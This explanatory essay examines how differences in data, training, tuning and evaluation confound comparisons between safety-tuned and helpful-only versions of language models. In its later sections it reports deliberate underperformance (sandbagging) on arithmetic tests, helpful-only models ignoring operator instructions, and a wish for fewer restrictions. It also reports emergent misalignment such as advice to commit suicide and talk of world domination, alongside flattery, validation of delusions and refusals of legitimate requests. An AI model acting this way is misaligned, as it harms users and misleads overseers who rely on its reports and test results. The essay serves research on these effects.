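# Comparing safety-tuned and helpful-only versions of the same AI model: what confounds the result

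## What does a comparison of safety-tuned and helpful-only models measure?

AI developers and outside researchers sometimes give the same tests to two versions of one language model. The safety-tuned version has learned both to help its users and to avoid harm, which includes declining some requests. The helpful-only version has learned to carry out requests whether or not they are harmful. The difference between their scores on mathematics or programming measures the effect of giving a model values only if nothing else that affects the scores differs between the versions. When the helpful-only version scores higher, people often attribute the gap to those values and call it a capability cost, or alignment tax. But the versions usually also differ in their training data, amount of training, tuning effort, or how the test treats their answers. Each such difference is a confound, meaning something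 other than the thing under study that could produce the gap by itself.

Both variants start as the same base model, a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text over a very large body of writing. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They collect prompts, ask people to write good answers, and train the model to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a separate preference model, which predicts what people would pick, and use its predictions as the reward in a round of reinforcement learning. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each step needs repeated testing and fixing.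 Jan Leike, who worked on this kind of training at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the process took about nine months for GPT-3 and would later have taken about three, because the team could reuse its code and data.

The developer decides what people should prefer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) chose three criteria for an assistant, which should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, and when it claims 80% confidence it is right 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and politely refuses to aid in a dangerous act. These criteria conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues resolve the conflict in their definition of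 helpfulness, which calls for an attempt at the task only "as long as this isn't harmful". Roughly, the same process without that condition produces a helpful-only variant. The two variants then differ in value content, which is what training teaches about right and wrong conduct. At least in principle, value content is separate from the wording of the examples and the length of training.

### Why the size of the gap matters

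The loss of capability is relevant to a dispute about what developers should aim for. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, and he sets aside the question of what is right. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Seth Herd describes instruction-following as the de facto target of today's developers and still expects it to be easier to achieve than an AI with good values of its own.

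One commercial argument for stopping at instruction-following is that if instilling values makes a model less capable, the developer sells a weaker product. Leike argues that when companies have similar base models, customers who care about a capability move to whichever competitor hasn't reduced it. Because switching is easy, even a 10% loss might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more safety restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding synthetic text to pretraining data to improve a model's later conduct, similarly argues that developers are likelier to adopt a safety technique if it adds little complexity and does little harm to general capability.

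Others think developers should instil values anyway. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026) argues that AI should go beyond refusals and sometimes act for the benefit of people other than its user, and that companies should hold to this even under competitive pressure. That position can still hold if instilling values makes models less capable, provided the benefits to society are large enough. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, disputes that loss and argues that some alignment techniques make models more capable. Its main evidence is that GPT-4 is far more useful than the GPT-4 base model and that the leading labs have all adopted RLHF.

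A commenter on that post identified the weakness in comparing GPT-4 with its base model. The commenter expected that a model would be more capable if the people judging its answers looked only for helpfulness and ignored harm. GPT-4 and its base model differ by all of post-training, much of which teaches the model to be useful, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of values from the effect of everything else. The relevant comparison would have been between GPT-4 and a helpful-only version of it.

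### What counts as a cost

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* gives the usual definition of the term, which is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, where alignment loses nothing and there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum, where alignment destroys all performance. "Cost" could mean several things here, and Leike separates three.

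A performance tax, also called a "capability cost", exists when the more aligned model performs worse on some capability than the unaligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback that the alignment work requires. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following descendant of GPT-3, Leike's rough guess is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a base model and having one that is aligned enough to release. Test scores can measure only the performance tax.

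Leike also suggests expressing a performance tax as the extra computing power that the aligned model needs, when it is used, to reach Z again. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, the tax is 30% by the same method (Leike writes 40%, which counts all four answers as extra). A company can put a price on extra computation more easily than on a two-point drop in a test score.

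The alignment tax depends on the capability being tested. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), researchers trained a model by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated the run with eight seeds, or random starting points. The model lost 0.55 points on an extraction task, too little to detect, 3.52 on a task with structured JSON output, and 30.16 on a routing task. The average loss is about 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. Losses tended to be larger on tasks whose answer format matched the preference data less well, which hints that scores can be affected by the form of the training examples as well as by the values they express.

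The tax also depends on the baseline. Leike defines Z by the pretrained model, and against that baseline the tax on usefulness is strongly negative, because people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But he notes that this result leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may add their own tax, for example when a model refuses legitimate requests. A helpful-only baseline is meant to measure any such tax.

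### Before-and-after definitions

Many researchers take as their baseline the model as it stood just before safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper on safety training for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, give a formal version. Let J(θ) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, with θ₀ for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for the parameters after it. Then the safety tax is

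T = max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0).

Sun and colleagues write that this definition "directly attributes the reasoning degradation to the safety-alignment process". The formula assumes this attribution, because it counts the effects of all training between θ₀ and θ as effects of safety alignment. In *SAVeR²*, the model was first trained to imitate a more powerful model's safety reasoning, in a fixed pattern that runs from assessing the request to redirecting the user. It then went through reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts, mathematics, code and other material.

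The formula can miss a loss in performance even when the training is meant to protect reasoning. Suppose a model scores 60 at the start, would reach 66 after training on the mathematics and code alone, and reaches 63 after training on the full mixture. The formula gives a tax of zero because 63 is more than 60, even though adding the safety examples lowered the final score by three points.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Sun and colleagues use a better baseline. At each training step, they compare the joint update with the update that the reasoning data alone would have produced. To a first approximation, the loss in reasoning performance is −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the step size and ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ measures how far the adjustments from the safety examples and the reasoning examples agree. If the two adjustments conflict, the safety examples hurt reasoning. This method compares training with and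 without safety data, which is much closer to the comparison one wants. However, it still counts every effect of the safety examples as an effect of safety, including the effects of their length and style.

The "max" in the first formula is also a problem, because it gives a model that improves a tax of zero instead of a negative one. Chance errors therefore no longer cancel out. If safety training has no real effect, and the measured difference varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the average recorded tax will be about 0.8 points.

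*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses an earlier baseline, the pretrained model. It defines the tax as that model's score on general tests minus its score after one or more stages of post-training, which may include supervised fine-tuning. This definition attributes the effects of all post-training, good or bad, to safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax* compares GPT-4 with its base model in the same way, but finds a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That definition assumes the loss is inevitable, so it can't help test whether it is, however one interprets the 2025 experiments on reasoning models that popularized the term.

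*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) gives an idea of how large the error from a careless before-and-after subtraction can be. The paper compares the internal activity of three open models of seven to nine billion parameters with that of their base versions. In the usual comparison, the aligned model gets its input in a chat format that the base model has never seen, so the subtraction mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of formatting. In these models, this inflated the effective rank of the change (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the activity shifted) by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. A further correction, which subtracts one difference from another to cancel what they share, raised the match with a known "refusal direction" from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. A careless subtraction of test scores makes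 the same mistake, but correcting it may not shrink a capability gap by a similar factor.

### The problem in symbols

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions of this kind as questions about cause and effect. A training recipe ψ is everything a developer controls about training: the architecture, the data, the random seeds and so on. A treatment a is a change to the recipe. The effect of the treatment on an outcome y, such as a benchmark score, is

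τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. The ideal experiment trains both versions. At the scale of the largest models this is too expensive, and researchers often compare models that already exist, which differ in many ingredients at once. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families, which need far less computing power to reach a given score. Better architecture could explain that. So could the training data, which over the same years developers have increasingly tuned to resemble the benchmark tasks.

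For the two variants the ingredients are as follows. Let Y(v, d, c, t, e) be the expected score of a model with value content v, training data of a certain quality and form d, amount of training c and tuning effort t, under evaluation e. Tuning effort is the number of settings and runs that the developers tried before they chose a version to report. Write H for the helpful-only variant and S for the safety-tuned one. The wanted effect is

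Y(v_H, d, c, t, e) − Y(v_S, d, c, t, e),

and the published gap is usually

Y(v_H, d_H, c_H, t_H, e_H) − Y(v_S, d_S, c_S, t_S, e_S).

One letter changes in the first expression, while all five may change in the second. Even e can differ when both variants take the same test, because one may lose marks for refusing to answer and the other never refuses.

In a hypothetical comparison, the safety-tuned variant scores 71 and the helpful-only variant scores 75 after the same amount of training. The researchers then remove the other differences one at a time.

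| Comparison | Safety-tuned | Helpful-only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| After giving both equal data | 73 | 75 | 2 |
| After giving both equal tuning as well | 74 | 75 | 1 |
| After also counting refusals separately | 74.6 | 75 | 0.4 |

At most a tenth of the published gap came from values reducing the model's ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of what 26 models know about cultural matters, provides a real example of the refusal step. Refusals on sensitive questions rose with alignment training, but so did the average score on the sensitive questions that the models answered, from about 0.476 for base models to about 0.658 for instruction-tuned ones. Marking refusals as wrong answers would make the extra refusals look like lost knowledge.

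The remaining 0.4 may also be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Giving both variants the same questions reduces this error, but variation between training runs adds to it. If the two scores were independent, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.2 points would take about 94,000 questions. In a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

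#### The order of the steps

The table's split of two points for data and one for tuning depends on which change is made first. Suppose tuning helps more when the data are good, so that equal tuning alone would have raised the score from 71 to only 71.5, while both changes together still give 74. Researchers who start with tuning will attribute 0.5 points to it and 2.5 to data. The two splits differ because data and tuning interact, and the size of the interaction is 74 − 73 − 71.5 + 71 = 0.5 points.

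*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021), a paper on marriage statistics, uses instant coffee as a comparison. Coffee needs both powder and water, but a step-by-step account credits it entirely to whichever was added last. Where the interaction is counted can reverse a conclusion. In Romanian data from 1977 to 1992, the estimated effect of changing marital preferences on the share of couples with equal education turns from negative to positive if the interaction is counted towards preferences. Naszodi recommends reporting the interaction as a separate term. For the model comparison, this gives 2 points for data, 0.5 for tuning and 0.5 for the two together.

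*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with forecasting exercises, offers another remedy. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Data would get 2.25 points and tuning 0.75. The credits add up to the whole gap and don't depend on which order someone chooses, but the method can require training many models. Five factors have 120 orders and 32 combinations of settings. Changing the evaluation needs no new training, so those combinations require 16 trained models, plus any repeats with new seeds.

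Interactions also affect the estimated effect of values. The 0.4 in the table is the effect for a model with the helpful-only variant's data and tuning. If the researchers had instead given the helpful-only variant the safety-tuned model's poorer data and lighter tuning, they might have found an effect of 1.5, or none. Either result would be correct for the data and tuning used, which is why König and colleagues define their effect for a particular recipe ψ. Askell and colleagues saw a similar interaction when they gave models a long prompt of 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt lowered the test scores of small models and left those of large ones about the same.

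Another difficulty is that an experimenter cannot vary v alone. A model learns values from text, and text that expresses different values also uses different words. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about experiments that change one fact in a prompt. The change is always a compound treatment, consisting of the fact and the wording that conveys it, so "the effect of the fact" has no unique meaning. The same holds for training examples. A developer can teach caution through curt refusals or long explanations, and the two may reduce the model's performance by different amounts. An experimenter can therefore measure only how much performance drops when particular examples are used to teach particular values, but can check whether the result holds when the wording changes.

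### The effect of values and the gap between the best models

People who argue about the alignment tax tend to confuse two quantities. One is the effect of values with all else equal, given by the expression in which only v changes. The other is the gap between the best helpful-only model and the best safety-tuned model a developer could build, using the data, training and tuning that suit each model.

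The gap between the two variants on the same recipe can differ from the gap between their best scores. Let x_H be the recipe that suits the helpful-only variant best and x_S the one that suits the safety-tuned variant best, under a common evaluation. Suppose the helpful-only variant scores 75 and the safety-tuned variant 72 with x_H, while they score 74.2 and 74 with x_S. With all else equal, the gap is 3 points on x_H and 0.2 on x_S. The best-against-best gap is 75 − 74 = 1. It must fall between the two same-recipe gaps because each variant does at least as well on its own best recipe as on the other's. A careful experiment on a single recipe can therefore bound the best-against-best gap from one side, if that recipe is the best one for one of the variants.

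The bound fails when instilling values uses up resources. If writing and checking the value examples takes a fifth of the budget, the developer can no longer afford some recipes for the safety-tuned variant that were available for the helpful-only one. The development tax then becomes a performance tax, and the best-against-best gap can exceed the all-else-equal effect on either recipe. The gap could be large even if the values themselves did not reduce ability at all.

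The commercial argument for pure instruction-following depends on the performance gap between the best achievable version of each variant. Customers compare finished products and do not care whether one is weaker because of its values or because its developers ran out of time. Anyone who replies that safety tuning reduces performance only slightly must also show that this gap is small. It would be enough to show that adding the values to the helpful-only variant's best training recipe barely changes performance, as long as teaching them takes few resources. A published gap approximates the best-against-best gap only if the developers improved both variants about as much as they could.

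Claims about values themselves, such as that caution gets in the way of reasoning or that good values make a model more able, need evidence of the all-else-equal effect. The evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful supports neither claim. Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* made a related distinction between the average effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness and the difference in difficulty between building a safe, transformative AI and building a dangerous one. Alignment work could make systems more useful on average while the safe AI remained harder to build, and in a race the difference in difficulty is what matters.

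How much a given gap matters also depends on the use. Leike points out that an AI doing alignment research inside a laboratory doesn't have to compete for customers. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing a new system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. In some circumstances, he would accept a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times.

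## What else changes when a helpful-only variant is made?

A developer can make a helpful-only variant by saving a copy of the model before it learns to avoid harm, repeating the post-training without the safety examples, or training a finished safety-tuned model to comply. Each method changes something besides the model's values, and these changes shift test scores in different directions. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a gap between the two variants unless they know which method the developer used.

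### Three routes

Branching off works when a developer teaches helpfulness first and harm avoidance later. The helpful-only variant is then a copy saved partway through training, and the safety-tuned variant is the same model after the remaining stages. If those stages contain only safety examples, the model may get worse at mathematics because it is no longer being trained on it, and the same number of examples about cooking might have caused the same decline. If the later stages also include mathematics and programming, the safety-tuned variant gets extra training in those subjects and may score higher even if learning to avoid harm made it less capable.

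The result of a comparison depends a lot on when during training the developer saves the snapshot. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written set of rules for the model. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Scores on a science test and an instruction-following test fell after the first stage but had returned to roughly their original level by the end. Someone who compared the original model with the first-stage snapshot would have reported a drop in capability that later training reversed.

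OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o mainly by filtering safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The company then trained the model to answer every query, with an automatic scorer supplying the reward. The variant therefore had extra training as well as missing some of the usual training.

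Leaving out the safety data changes either the amount of training or its mix. Suppose the post-training data hold 100,000 examples, 15,000 of them about safety. Without those, the helpful-only variant trains on 15% fewer examples. To keep the amount equal, the developer can repeat the remaining examples so that the variant sees each one about 1.18 times on average, but it then gets 18% more practice at mathematics and programming than the safety-tuned variant. The developer can instead add 15,000 harmless examples, which makes the variant a matched control, a comparison model with the same amount and form of training but neutral content. The choice of content can still affect the result, since 15,000 extra mathematics problems would skew the comparison on a mathematics test.

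A filter that deletes refusals may also remove examples that train honesty rather than harm avoidance, such as answers in which the model rightly declines because the user forgot to attach a file.

A model can also avoid harm without any safety examples in its post-training. OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini without safety data, and Wang and colleagues note that it still refuses in some domains. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) reports something similar for several base models that were taught to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. The models also followed instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful requests. Presumably they learned this from their pretraining text, which now contains a great deal of writing by and about AI assistants.

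When a developer makes a helpful-only variant by training a finished safety-tuned model to comply, the variant has had more training than the safety-tuned model and inherits whatever the safety training did to its abilities. Suppose safety training lowers a model's capability score from 75 to 72, and the later training changes only its willingness to comply. Both variants then score 72, so the comparison doesn't show the three-point loss. If the later training lowers the score by another two points, the helpful-only variant scores 70, and safety training appears to have improved the model.

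The size of that last loss varies widely. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) found that two ways of removing refusals from the same six models lowered general scores by an average of 13.4% and 2.2%. Two helpful-only variants of one model can therefore differ more from each other than many people expect either to differ from a safety-tuned version.

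The earlier values can also continue to affect the model. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues took the original gpt-oss-20b and versions that had first learned the constitution, and rewarded them for answering harmful requests that came in one particular form. They then read the reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The models with the constitution produced an argument that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. If a helpful-only variant's reasoning includes such arguments, its traces will differ from those of a model that never had the rules, and its answers might also differ on some tasks.

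In the same experiment, an effect that could easily be credited to the models' values had another cause. Halfway through the training, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, against 82% for the original model. A model that had learned the constitution without its rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay must come from something in the training other than that rule.

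### What Anthropic discloses about its helpful-only variants

Anthropic builds helpful-only variants of its Claude models to test for dangerous capabilities, and it describes these tests in the system cards it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals tended to lower scores on tests of whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic therefore took several of these scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model also mostly worked with such a snapshot. Anthropic used the final model for the automated tests about novel weapons.

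For a judgement about weapons, the variant only has to be about as capable as the released model, and Anthropic calls its snapshot "representative". A difference of two points would hardly affect that judgement, but it may be the whole effect that researchers hope to measure in a study of the alignment tax.

Anthropic also uses helpful-only variants to test whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. In July 2026, it reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of running one by itself, while the fully trained version refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares different models instead, and reports that the helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Neither result measures the difference in ability between two variants of one model, because the first includes a refusal, which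 doesn't show what the model could have done, and the second compares different models.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the cards how it makes these variants, and it describes them differently from one card to the next. For Claude Opus 4.6, it described snapshots in which "safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", which could mean that it skipped this training or reversed it. It describes the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, and that of Opus 5.5 as having "reduced safety training", so presumably some. Anthropic doesn't disclose where the variant branched off, how much training it then had, or how much effort went into tuning it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a comparison would favour the helpful-only variant or the safety-tuned one. Anthropic's description of the Mythos 5.1 snapshot as "earlier" suggests that it had missed some training, but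 the missing part could have taught values, programming or both.

"Safeguards" has two meanings in these documents, so readers could mistake Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for a safety-tuned model and its helpful-only variant. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, like helpful-only variants, as having no safeguards. But Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only variant, because it has the same training in values as Fable 5.1 and identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The two differ in the filters that Anthropic puts around the model to block certain requests, so a gap between their scores would measure the effect of those filters.

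Anthropic's helpful-only variants don't always comply. The one for Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic had also checked an earlier model for this kind of behaviour. According to that model's card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

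Poor calibration is harder to spot than a refusal. Experts working with Mythos 5.1 found that it offered optimistic plans and played down real obstacles until challenged. Anthropic saw some of these problems outside the helpful-only variant too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts a novel weapons programme would need, partly because of its poor technical calibration. If the helpful-only variant has worse judgement than the released model, the experts' tests may have made the released model look less dangerous than it is.

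### Side effects in five existing models

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a paper from a fellowship programme linked to Anthropic, tested five helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's own versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fourth, Jinx, was a version of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fifth was a copy of the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that someone had altered to stop it refusing.

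Some of these models showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior on unrelated topics. Jinx was the most misaligned. In response to eight open-ended questions, it often suggested dangerous or criminal actions or expressed a wish for world domination, and it sometimes cited invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers far less often, and most of these expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers consider this a natural generalization from training against refusals, but a dangerous preference in a highly capable model. The altered Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned.

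Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault and often refused harmful requests. Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. When Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx did comply and the user then asked about the answer, they often expressed regret and disavowed it as inappropriate. The researchers conclude that these two models had probably not learned helpful-only behavior very deeply.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to refuse, though they could obey other system prompts. So "helpful-only" is not quite the right name for them, since a model that only followed instructions would have refused. These models had learned to comply with the user's request, even when the operator told them not to.

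Four of the five, all except Sonnet 4.5, supported users who described delusions. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse harmful requests can also teach it not to question absurd statements. This could lower its score on any test that requires it to notice a false premise, even if its general ability to reason is unchanged.

Removing refusals from a Qwen3.5 model exposed the effects of other training. On questions about topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the original model gave the government's framing 72.5% of the time and refused 21% of the time, for a combined 93.5%. The altered copy never refused and gave the government's framing 96.5% of the time. Whoever altered the model had removed the refusals but left the political content in place. Among Anthropic's three helpful-only models, the highest combined rate of refusals and government framing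 was 6.7%.

The researchers also tested for deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. They gave each model simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal from its system prompt. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the safety-tuned Opus 4.5. In the reasoning traces, the safety-tuned model often identified the situation as a test and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only model explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, which may explain the difference. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their safety-tuned counterparts, or less often.

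An ordinary mathematics benchmark gives a model no reason to fail, so this result need not distort a comparison of mathematics scores. It is a more serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use the helpful-only variant in those tests to see what the safety-tuned one would withhold.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found side effects in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. On 44 prompts that might elicit such answers, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned before any further training. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Most of the rest were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so obedience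 can't explain these answers. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the helpful-only training, which had rewarded insults and dangerous instructions when users asked for them.

Later training can make this worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only GPT-4o further on harmless human-written data, its misalignment rose in some cases, to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more answers of the same kinds. They also trained both variants of several models to give bad advice. Imitation training made the helpful-only and safety-tuned variants of GPT-4o misaligned to a similar degree, but reinforcement learning made the helpful-only variant of o3-mini substantially more misaligned than the safety-tuned one. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. Giving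 two variants the same further training doesn't make them comparable if they started with different characters.

### Which part of the training is responsible?

The companies have not published how they trained most of the five models in *(Mis)generalization*, so the researchers could not trace the side effects to their causes. They instead trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. The simple version of their training used examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus math problems to preserve general ability. It reproduced many of the same faults. The models became somewhat misaligned, and generally more so as training went on. They also expressed regret, flattered users and ignored system prompts that told them to refuse.

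Any additional training might have disturbed a finished model in this way. To check, the researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with the compliance data replaced by an equal quantity of harmless examples. These control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so fine-tuning alone can't account for the damage, and the content of the compliance examples mattered. Most comparisons of helpful-only and safety-tuned models lack this kind of matched control. However, this control covers only the supervised stage and tests only conduct. Comparing the mathematics and programming scores of the same two groups would show whether compliance training also reduces ability.

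"Content" here still includes more than values. Examples that all teach a model to comply with harmful requests can have different effects depending on how the answers are written. The researchers tried compliance examples from three different models. The prompts were identical and the answers had all passed a check for harmfulness, but the amount of misalignment varied with the source of the answers. They regard these experiments as cursory and draw no stronger conclusion. A commenter who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that neutral, plain answers caused much less misalignment than openly obedient or enthusiastic ones.

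In these experiments, training against refusals often produced more misalignment when it started from a base model than from a safety-tuned one. This happened even though a base model has no safety training to undo, and so might seem likely to give a cleaner helpful-only variant.

### Giving the helpful-only model a character

Many of the faults were avoidable. The researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave, beyond just complying, and trained models to adopt it. One version added conversations about the constitution to the earlier training, and a fuller version also added synthetic documents based on it. Both versions kept compliance high and reduced misalignment, expressions of regret and disregard for system prompts. In the Qwen models, they also reduced political censorship.

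The models still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent it. The fuller version also brought back underperformance. On the arithmetic test, models trained with the synthetic documents held back significantly more often than the safety-tuned models or the other helpful-only models the researchers had trained. They occasionally did so even when the system prompt gave them no goal, and their reasoning traces then referred to an invented one, such as being deployed. A developer who chose this variant for its good behaviour would measure ability less reliably on that kind of test.

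The two helpful-only variants of Haiku also reasoned differently. The one trained on the conversations alone spent more of its reasoning on its own rules. It often cited its constitution and, when a request was harmful, produced reminders that it need not deliberate about safety. The variant also trained on the documents almost never mentioned the constitution and mostly kept to the task.

Even the better-made models did not have a fully consistent character. The fuller version of Haiku often described itself as helpful, honest and harmless when users asked how it had been trained. Helpful-only training also made models less warm. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something unrelated, safety-tuned models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models only answered the question. A system prompt that called for compassion partly restored the sympathy.

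The researchers had to specify many of the desired behaviours one by one, including obedience to system prompts that call for refusals. They point out that developers of safety-tuned models do the same. Making a good helpful-only variant therefore takes its own development work and tuning, beyond omitting the safety work.

### Why the helpful-only variant is not a neutral baseline

A helpful-only model has value content too. It has learned that it should comply, and depending on how its developer taught this, it may also have learned to flatter, to want fewer restrictions or to put an assigned goal above accuracy. Suppose there were a model with neutral value content v₀. With data, training, tuning and evaluation held fixed, the gap between the helpful-only and safety-tuned variants splits into two parts:

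Y(v_H) − Y(v_S) = [Y(v₀) − Y(v_S)] − [Y(v₀) − Y(v_H)].

The first bracket is the capability lost by giving the model the safety-tuned character, and the second is the capability lost by giving it the helpful-only one. If each loss is two points, the gap is zero. If a careless developer makes a helpful-only variant that loses four points, the safety-tuned model scores two points higher, even though its values still reduce its ability by two points.

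No one has a model with content v₀ to compare against. Even a base model trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics may refuse harmful requests. The lack of a v₀ model matters little to a developer choosing between two particular models. But supporting the general claim that values make models less capable requires evidence from several helpful-only characters, or from experiments that replace one set of values with another and keep everything else the same.

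### Missing knowledge

Some developers also make models safer by withholding knowledge. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Anthropic seems to have done something similar with Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness in offensive hacking partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

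The 9.5-point loss is a drop in ability that Moonshot intended, and it isn't evidence about the effect of values. How much a model knows about cyberattacks doesn't determine whether it will attempt one when a user asks. Training a model to comply can reveal knowledge that its refusals hid, but it can't by itself supply material the model never learned. If a helpful-only variant also scores poorly on the hacking test, refusals are unlikely to be the main reason.

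Averages can hide the distinction. If one of ten equally weighted tests in a benchmark suite is about hacking, a 9.5-point loss on that test lowers the average by 0.95 points if the other nine scores stay the same. A reader who sees only the average could mistake this for a general capability loss of about one point. Removing the material might also unintentionally weaken related skills, such as finding and repairing security flaws. To check for this, Moonshot would have to compare the two versions on defensive security and ordinary programming as well as on attacks.

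## Did the first helpful-only comparisons use equal data?

The first helpful-only comparisons did not use equal data. In the founding study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained one set of assistants to be helpful and harmless and another to be helpful only. They had far more helpfulness data than harmlessness data, and most of the helpfulness data came from better models. The people who collected the two kinds of data also had opposite instructions. Other people who judged the assistants on helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only one. Bai and colleagues did not measure whether learning to be harmless made an assistant worse at tasks with a right answer, although readers often cite their paper on that question.

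### Three rounds of data

Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into abusive language or into helping with something like a bank robbery. Each choice gave one comparison for training a preference model. The work went through three rounds, each with better models than the last.

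| Round | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | First assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, replaced about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

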